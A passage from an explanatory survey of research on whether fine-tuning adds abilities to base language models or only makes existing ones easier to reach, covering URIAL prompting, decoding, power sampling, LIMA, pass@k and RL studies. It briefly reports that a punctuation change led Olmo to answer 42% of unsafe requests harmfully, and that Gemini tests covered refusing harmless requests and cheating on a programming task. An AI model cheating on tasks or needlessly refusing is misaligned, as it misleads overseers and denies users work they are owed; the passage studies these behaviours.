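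Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 requests. For 800 ordinary requests, GPT-4 scored the answers' helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement from 1 to 5. For the other 200, which were harmful requests or attempts to provoke bad behaviour, ChatGPT scored the answers' safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Headings only | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
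|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their tuned versions, and Llama-2-70B almost matched gpt-3.5-turbo's 4.75. The third, Llama-2-7B, still trailed its chat version, almost entirely because it scored 4.29 on safety and the chat version scored 5.00. On the other five measures, it averaged 4.34, compared with 4.36 for the chat version.

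Huang, Li and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered (*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, 2024). With Llama-2-70B, the full prompt scored 4.83 and the three examples alone scored 4.73. Without the examples, the system prompt and headings scored 3.81, lower than Llama-2-7B scored with any version of the prompt that included the examples.

The style of the examples matters a great deal. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when the example answers were plain. The researchers chose the URIAL style partly because they had noticed that ChatGPT and similar models often answer in lists, presumably because of human feedback. URIAL shows that about 1,000 tokens are enough to convey to a base model much of what preference tuning had revealed about people's tastes. It doesn't show that preference data is unnecessary, since its prompt borrows some of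 those findings.

GPT-4 is a tuned model and may favour the same style. Human judges saw less of a difference. When they compared answers to 100 requests, they called 71% of the Mistral comparisons a tie, preferring URIAL in 20% and the tuned model in 9%. Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing tuning with URIAL in every case, and say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

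### Follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found larger gaps on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4-Base, the untuned version of GPT-4. Each cell in the table gives the base model's score with URIAL, then the tuned model's score.

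| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 8.96 | 5.04, 9.03 | 6.50, 8.99 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71, 8.96 | 5.09, 8.51 | 6.40, 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95, 8.27 | 5.31, 7.73 | 6.13, 8.00 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99, 8.06 | 5.55, 7.21 | 6.27, 7.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61, 7.37 | 6.61, 7.03 | 7.11, 7.20 |

GPT-4-Base was 1 point behind GPT-4 on the first turn and 4 points behind on the second. Missing knowledge probably isn't the reason, since RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. The scores by subject also fit this, since GPT-4-Base came closest to GPT-4 in mathematics (5.98 against 6.80) and was furthest behind in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95). But the benchmark has only ten questions per subject, and Llama-3-70B was far behind its tuned version in mathematics (3.80 against 7.35).

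On the first turn, URIAL beat tuning only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B version 0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models. Developers may also have become better at tuning. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2, the tuned Mistral-7B's first-turn score rose from 7.31 to 8.06, while the base model's score with URIAL fell from 7.49 to 6.99.

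### More examples, wrong examples and two-turn examples

Zhao and colleagues then tried up to 50 examples with Mistral-7B v0.2 and up to 250 with Llama-3.1-8B, using high-quality responses written by GPT-4-Turbo. First-turn scores rose until the prompt had between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that a model can infer the style of response from examples but gets too weak a signal to learn much else. This fits the Bayesian picture of prompting, in which further examples add little evidence once a few have made it nearly certain that the document consists of helpful answers.

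Choosing examples carefully helped more than just adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example and kept the best, then added a fifth and sixth in the same way. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. However, they had selected the examples by their scores on MT-Bench itself, and the gains on another benchmark were less consistent.

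They also fine-tuned the base models on the same data. With Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting gave almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompts, which had 20 to 30. But fine-tuning did better on the second turn, even though its examples all had only one turn. Adding more single-turn examples to the prompt lowered second-turn scores, eventually below those of the base model without examples.

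To test whether the content of the examples matters, Zhao and colleagues paired the questions with the wrong answers. The table gives first-turn scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B v0.2, three examples | Llama-3.1-8B, six examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 7.81 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Random answers from the same subject | 6.24 | 5.49 |
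| Each answer moved to another question | 5.04 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from other subjects | 4.13 | 4.36 |

With three examples, the answers alone worked nearly as well as complete question-answer pairs, so the model seems to have picked up mainly the style of the answers. Pairing questions with the wrong answers worked worse than giving no examples. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, and if none of the answers there match their questions, an answer that doesn't match the user's question fits the pattern. But earlier research found that wrong labels in the examples often do little harm in classification tasks, possibly because even a wrong label shows the model which labels it can choose from.

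The same tendency helps explain the poor follow-ups, since URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and Mistral's from 5.55 to 5.68. Keeping the original examples and adding a separately labelled group of three two-turn conversations worked better, raising the scores to 6.71 and 6.31 and closing about half of the second-turn gap with the tuned models. Adding six conversations instead of three didn't help further. The researchers didn't report this test for GPT-4-Base, so its 4-point gap might be smaller with a better prompt.

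### Decoding settings

Part of URIAL's success comes from how Lin and colleagues sampled from the base models. They used temperature 0 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, because a base model can otherwise get stuck repeating itself. Zhao and colleagues used a penalty of 1.15 and varied temperature and top-p for Mistral-7B v0.2. At temperature 0, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

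Without examples in its prompt, the base model's score depended heavily on the sampling settings, especially temperature. With URIAL, every combination worked about equally well except a temperature of 1 with top-p at 1, which lets the program draw any token, however unlikely. The tuned model scored about the same with every combination.

Ordinary sampling, at temperature 1, can make a base model look less capable than it is, because even rare bad tokens add up over a long answer. A reader may conclude that the model can't answer the question, when a lower temperature would have produced a reasonable answer. Tuning changes the probabilities so that ordinary sampling works well, and users of a tuned model don't have to find good settings.

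MT-Bench probably understates how much the examples still matter, though. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests, GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. A mediocre answer can get 6 out of 10 on MT-Bench but will rarely win this comparison. With the same decoding settings, the Mistral base model's win rate was 2.9% without examples, 12.0% with one and 14.9% with ten. Good decoding settings can keep a base model coherent, but they give it no information about what kind of answer the user wants.

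### Sampling whole answers

Lowering the temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. Power sampling, the method in Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), instead favours answers that are likely as a whole. It aims to draw each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x and α is greater than 1.

A variant of the paper's example shows how power sampling differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose a model can begin a solution with step A or step B. Step A has a probability of 40% and leads to one solution. Step B has a probability of 60% and leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. At temperature 0.5, the program squares 0.4 and 0.6 and rescales them, so it picks A 31% of the time. At temperature 0 it never picks A, although the most likely complete solution begins with A. Power sampling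 with α at 2 squares the probabilities of the four complete solutions, giving 0.16 for the one that starts with A and 0.04 for each of the others. The program then picks A 57% of the time.

For real text, a program can't list every possible answer. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two answers at a time. The program writes a draft x, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it to get a new draft x′. It accepts the new draft with probability

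min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)]}

where q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current draft is x. With enough repetitions, the drafts appear in the desired proportions. Karan and Du set α to 4 and extended the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted rewrites after each. On mathematics problems, this generated about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

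They compared power sampling with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems rather than answers people approved of. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
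| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 74.0% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a low temperature alone provided about two thirds of RL's gain on MATH-500, and power sampling provided nearly 90%. On programming, which the RL training didn't cover, power sampling did better than RL for both models. Power sampling also kept more variety in the answers. When Karan and Du sampled many answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling solved more of the problems at least once than the RL model did.

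The study's largest improvement was on HumanEval, from 21% to 73%, but the model was Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Because that model was already instruction-tuned, the result is weak evidence about base models. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends the method by using the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

Power sampling helped much less with general requests. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose only from 7.1% to 8.6%. The method works when likely answers tend to be good ones, which seems truer of mathematics than of open-ended writing. Likelihood was also a poor guide to quality in OpenAI's summarization study.

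### Opening words

Prompts can also strongly affect how well a base model reasons. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, MATH-500 scores depend heavily on the worked examples in the prompt, and longer solutions generally help. Its developers left out the examples for harder problems because examples can limit how long the model reasons.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B's answers began with a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

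The researchers found these openings without using an answer key. For each model, they listed 20 openings that it was already fairly likely to produce. They then had the model answer each of 30 practice problems 16 times with each opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

Longer answers explain only part of the improvement. The "Okay" opening increased Olmo's average answer length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers about twice that long and scored worse than using no set opening. "Okay" also kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, for any limit of at least 1,000 tokens.

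The effect of opening with "Okay" seems to come from the training data. In a late stage of next-token training, Olmo's developers included machine-written reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length, and 83% of these texts began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues ran a shorter version of this stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. When answers opened with "Chicken", the resulting model got 37% right, compared with 2% for a model trained on the original data. On one problem, the model trained on the original data responded to "Chicken" by inventing a different problem about chicken nuggets.

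Like "Answer:" at the end of a GPT-3 prompt, the opening gives the model evidence about what kind of text comes next. But it has to come early. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, while inserting it at the start of the third or a later paragraph gave at most 30%, which was worse than not inserting it.

The same two tokens affected how the model handled harmful requests. Olmo gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests with the "Okay" opening that had helped in mathematics, and to 42% with a version that differed only in punctuation and spacing. A prompt can bring out fairly careful behaviour in a base model, but a tiny change to the prompt can remove it.

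These openings don't work for every model or task. "Alright," didn't improve Qwen3-14B's programming score, and none of the openings tested worked well for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues compared the base models only with versions that had gone straight to RL, not with models tuned in several stages. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before developers began adding machine-written reasoning like that in Olmo's training data, so "Okay" would probably not have had the same effect on davinci.

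## Whether fine-tuning adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach

Prompts and decoding settings can bring out abilities that a base model rarely shows, but they can't establish whether tuning also adds abilities that no prompt would bring out. When a tuned model solves a problem that its base model got wrong, tuning may have added a new ability, or made an existing one more reliable or easier to prompt. More tests on the base model can help determine which of these happened.

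Suppose a tuned model solves a problem 80% of the time when a user simply asks. The table gives invented results for its base model in each case.

| What tuning did | Base model, plain request | Base model, best prompt found | At least one success in 256 attempts with that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an ability easier to prompt | 5% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Made an ability more reliable | 5% | 5% | nearly 100% |
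| Added an ability | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is pass@256. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula given earlier for best-of-n sampling. A zero in this column does not prove that the ability is missing, because another prompt or another thousand attempts might succeed. One round of tuning can also have different effects on different problems.

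### A thousand examples

The best-known case for the view that tuning adds little is *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with responses, and used no preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Reddit, wikiHow and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

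Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

These models all had different base models, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of tuning alone. Alpaca 65B is a better control because the researchers made it by tuning the same LLaMA model as LIMA on 52,000 examples. People still preferred LIMA's answers more often. OpenAI had similarly found that its 13,000 SFT prompts worked better than a million examples from public datasets.

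Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for tuning a model to act as an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Fu and colleagues had earlier argued that tuning mostly makes accessible abilities that ChatGPT's base model already had.

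Some of the follow-up tests support this. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers did not improve. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, was first trained on data with no dialogues and often lost track of conversations, failing in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained the model again, it failed in 1 of 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but 30 dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch. More likely, LLaMA could already converse and the dialogues made that ability easier to reach.

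But the ratings are weak evidence about abilities such as mathematics. Most of the test prompts asked for things like advice, recipes or stories, where style counts for a lot and raters can't easily check the facts.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Lin and colleagues, who designed the URIAL prompt, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. The tuned model first wrote an answer at temperature 0. At each position in that answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

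The table simplifies one of their examples, in which the answer to the user's question is the Chihuahua. In the simplified version, the tuned model writes "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua", and each word is one token. The ranks of "you" and "smallest" are invented.

| What the base model sees after the question | Tuned model's next token | Rank in the base model | Category |
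|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Thank | below third | shifted |
| Thank | you | first | unshifted |
| Thank you for asking! The | smallest | second | marginal |
| Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the | Chihuahua | first | unshifted |

The base model would probably not have opened by thanking the user. But once the answer reached the breed name, the base model chose the same breed as the tuned model.

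Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens from Llama-2-7B's chat version first, and 92.2% in its top three. Tokens outside the top three, called shifted tokens, were similarly rare when two other base models were compared with their SFT-tuned versions. Most shifted tokens were words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry". They were concentrated near the start of the answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's tokens ranked, on average, within the base model's top five.

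This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B already contained most of the facts in its chat version's answers, but weaker evidence that the two models are nearly equivalent.

### How a few tokens can change the whole answer

The method gives the base model a lot of help, because at every position it is given the tuned model's text instead of its own. On its own, the base model might follow the question about dogs with another question and never reach the point where "Chihuahua" is the obvious next word. Lin and colleagues found that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough for the base model to finish the answer fluently. As with the "Okay" opening for Olmo, a few early tokens can determine what kind of text follows.

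Even with a high rate of agreement, the two models' outputs can differ in many places. If the base model independently chose the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, it would reproduce ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. Actual token choices aren't independent, and many of the differences would be harmless synonyms. But in a mathematical solution, one wrong digit can matter more than many changes to words like "However".

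Comparing ranks also misses differences in probability. Suppose both models rank the right token first, but the base model gives it a probability of 40% and the tuned model 95%. The method counts this as complete agreement, but at temperature 1 the base model would choose a different token 60% of the time. Tuning could therefore make a model much more reliable without changing its first choices.

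In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that a minority of token positions has a large influence. They trained a second model to predict the score a reward model would give an unfinished answer, and used its predictions to adjust the base model's probabilities only where the base model was uncertain. Qwen3 base models with as few as 20% of their tokens adjusted this way matched or beat the developer's tuned versions in several tests.

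Adjusting the tokens at uncertain positions worked better than adjusting only the first tokens, so an answer can also go wrong later on. But the base models relied on a second model that was just as large and had been trained on a reward model's judgements. Another reward model scored the results.

### Gains that continue with more data

If tuning only taught style, improvement should stop once the model had learned the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly following a power law:

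P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for example, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its score.

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on the mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full sets of 7,500 and 2,700 examples.

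They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the set of primary-school problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. It apparently chose answers for their chatty style, regardless of whether they were correct. On the multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

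This undermines LIMA's ratings as evidence about reasoning and contradicts the prediction that a small set of examples is enough. It is less clear whether it contradicts the claim about pretraining. If a model gets 15% of problems right with one kind of tuning and 47% with another, it may have learned new mathematics or become more consistent at using the mathematics it had already learned, and accuracy on a single attempt can't show which.

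Another of the study's results suggests that tuning can substantially improve how a model uses what it already knows. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's stated knowledge cutoff. Before they gave either model any information about the events, the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a version tuned on multi-step questions answered 32%. The tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff, so it couldn't have supplied the answers. The tuned model was probably better at recalling relevant facts, guessing sensibly or answering in the right form.

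### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online.

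About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the imitation models scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Training on more conversations didn't help.

One example shows how the ratings could be so wrong. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, both ChatGPT and the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a concluding paragraph. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was completely wrong but just as confident in tone. A crowd worker without training in the subject would probably not notice the errors.

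These results fit the main claim of the superficial alignment hypothesis quite well, although they are sometimes cited against it. Tuning changed the models' style but left their knowledge roughly as it was after pretraining. The results do show that good ratings don't imply equal ability. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved results far more than adding imitation data, and they advise open-source developers to work on better base models.

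Narrow imitation worked better. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the Wikipedia test raised accuracy on that test sharply towards ChatGPT's. The 6,000 examples are unlikely to have covered most of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from better recall and from giving answers in the expected form.

### Measuring what is missing in bytes

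Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that avoids them. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has to reach a given score on a task and can use the model's parameters for free:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, using θ, is at least δ }

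Here T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's parameters and P is a program. If a very short program is enough to reach the required score, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough when it can use a pretrained model.

No method can find the shortest program with certainty, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best. Some contained a prompt with examples, some contained training data and fine-tuned the model before answering, and some contained a small set of new parameters to add to the model. A program's length includes these contents but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

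The researchers compressed prompts and training data using the model's own predictions. Text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so examples the model predicts well take up little space. A 100-token prompt whose tokens each had a probability of one quarter would need 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

The table gives results for three pretrained models. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

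| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K mathematics | 0.5 kilobytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 0.5 kilobytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (best found) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (best found) |

Without such a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU in translation. Half a kilobyte is about the length of a short paragraph, so the first and third results are strong evidence that the pretrained models already had these abilities. By contrast, no program got a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K.

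The 6.2-gigabyte program is about as large as SmolLM3, whose 3 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A much shorter program may exist, since the researchers' figures are upper limits and their largest training dataset was only about 4 megabytes.

After their developers tuned Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Before tuning, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of 625 kilobytes for its best mathematics score and one of about 3 megabytes for its best score on following instructions. Tuning had moved the information in those programs into the model's parameters, so users no longer have to supply it.

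On this view, LIMA and its critics measured different points on the same curve. A few examples or a good prompt can greatly improve results, but reaching the highest scores may take thousands of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a length at which tuning stops being superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

However, the measure doesn't settle whether tuning adds abilities. SmolLM3 scored 82.8% on GSM8K after its developers' tuning, 24 points more than the pretrained model scored with any program. Either the researchers missed some better programs, or tuning added something. The developers' tuning data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

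### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, and rewards only correct results. Style therefore can't explain an improvement, so if any form of RL teaches a model to solve new problems, RLVR should.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The mathematics experiments started from pure base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which the researchers gave no worked examples. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models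 caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only the first.

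The RL-trained models rarely solved a problem that their base models never did. In a separate experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. A base model might reach some correct answers by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

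The same study found that fine-tuning on another model's work can extend the range of problems a model solves. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much stronger R1 model. The tuned model solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts each was given. The study's clearest sign of new ability therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, the method that LIMA had used to argue that tuning is superficial. The results probably differ because R1's solutions contained methods that the smaller model would seldom have found, while LIMA's examples mostly demonstrated a way of answering.

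### Problems the model never solves

Some critics of this conclusion said that pass@k gives too much credit for correct answers with bad reasoning, and that RL performs better when the measure takes the reasoning into account. Other papers, including ProRL, argued that the RL runs had been too short, and reported that longer training does let models solve new problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to an obstacle that longer training may not remove. A common RL method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i the score

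Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the group, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training favours the successful solution. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will produce a success in a group of eight less than 1% of the time.

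Their remedy is to give the model a few solutions to learn from. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these, then ran RL on a wider set. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

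A process that includes RL can therefore extend what a model solves within 256 attempts. But the initial improvement came from a teacher's solutions, so this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' finding about RL alone. At least three of the five models had also been tuned earlier, so the results are less informative about base models.

### Re-testing the pass@k results

More careful statistics have weakened some of the original evidence. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine publicly released RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one narrowly met the standard for a real crossover, in which the RL-trained model clearly beats its base model with few attempts and clearly trails it with many. No model met the standard after a correction for running several tests.

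Answer length was a large part of the problem. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit in 31% of its answers, while ProRL, the model trained from it, did in only 2%. Scoring unfinished answers as wrong can hide a crossover or create a false one.

Chen Yang then tested models on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two RL-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model after somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. One was ProRL, whose developers had argued for longer training. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. The starting models had already been fine-tuned on R1's solutions, so they were not base models.

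The losses came from a small group of problems, while other hard problems became several times easier. The starting model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models, success collapsed in this way on between 2% and 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, usually because RL had made the model repeat the same wrong answer. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model still failed on most of these problems.

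A controlled experiment started with a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 3,000 new problems, four versions trained with RL fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout. The pattern Yue and colleagues described therefore occurs in at least some models, though less generally than their first results suggested.

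### Finishing, reliability and reach

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems, and divided the improvement on a single attempt into parts. "Finishing" comes from completing more answers within the length limit. "Reliability" comes from getting more of the completed answers right. "Reach" comes from problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases.

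With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of the RL-trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models had more tokens. On problems where the RL-trained models had done better at the shorter limit, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80% with about 64,000 tokens. The RL-trained models had scored 68% on these problems at the shorter limit.

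When the starting model already had enough space, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Even that may overstate the new abilities, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time. Shan Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved. Only about five of them (3.5%) still looked like new abilities.

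For models like these, RL on checkable problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. That still helps someone who asks once and can't tell which of 100 answers is right. Much larger RL runs may not have the same limits. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate that RL and other training after pretraining grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. InstructGPT's tuning used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so the smaller experiments are probably a better guide to the GPT-3 family than to the newest models.

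### How much SFT determines by itself

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found that later stages such as RL add little to Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been through every stage, with versions given only the SFT stage after pretraining. The results were very similar on all the tests, which covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, responses to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts.

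These tests measured how the models behave, not how well they solve problems, so RL may still have improved their abilities a lot. The comparison also left out the pretrained models without SFT. One reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that without them, it is impossible to tell how much of the models' behavior came from SFT and how much from pretraining.

SFT can also pass on the effects of earlier RL. Developers often use an existing tuned model, called the teacher, to write the responses for SFT. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) compares the results of training the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with responses from different teachers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the new model's outputs often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, as its teacher's did. This behavior went away when the responses came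 from a mixture of models from two other companies.

Deleting the prompts whose responses mentioned dates had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's responses with the other models' removed the habit. The model had apparently learned the habit from the responses as a whole, roughly as the persona selection model would predict. Some of a model's behaviour can therefore come from RL even if the model itself was never trained with RL, as may be true of text-davinci-002.

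## Losses in variety, calibration and chess after tuning

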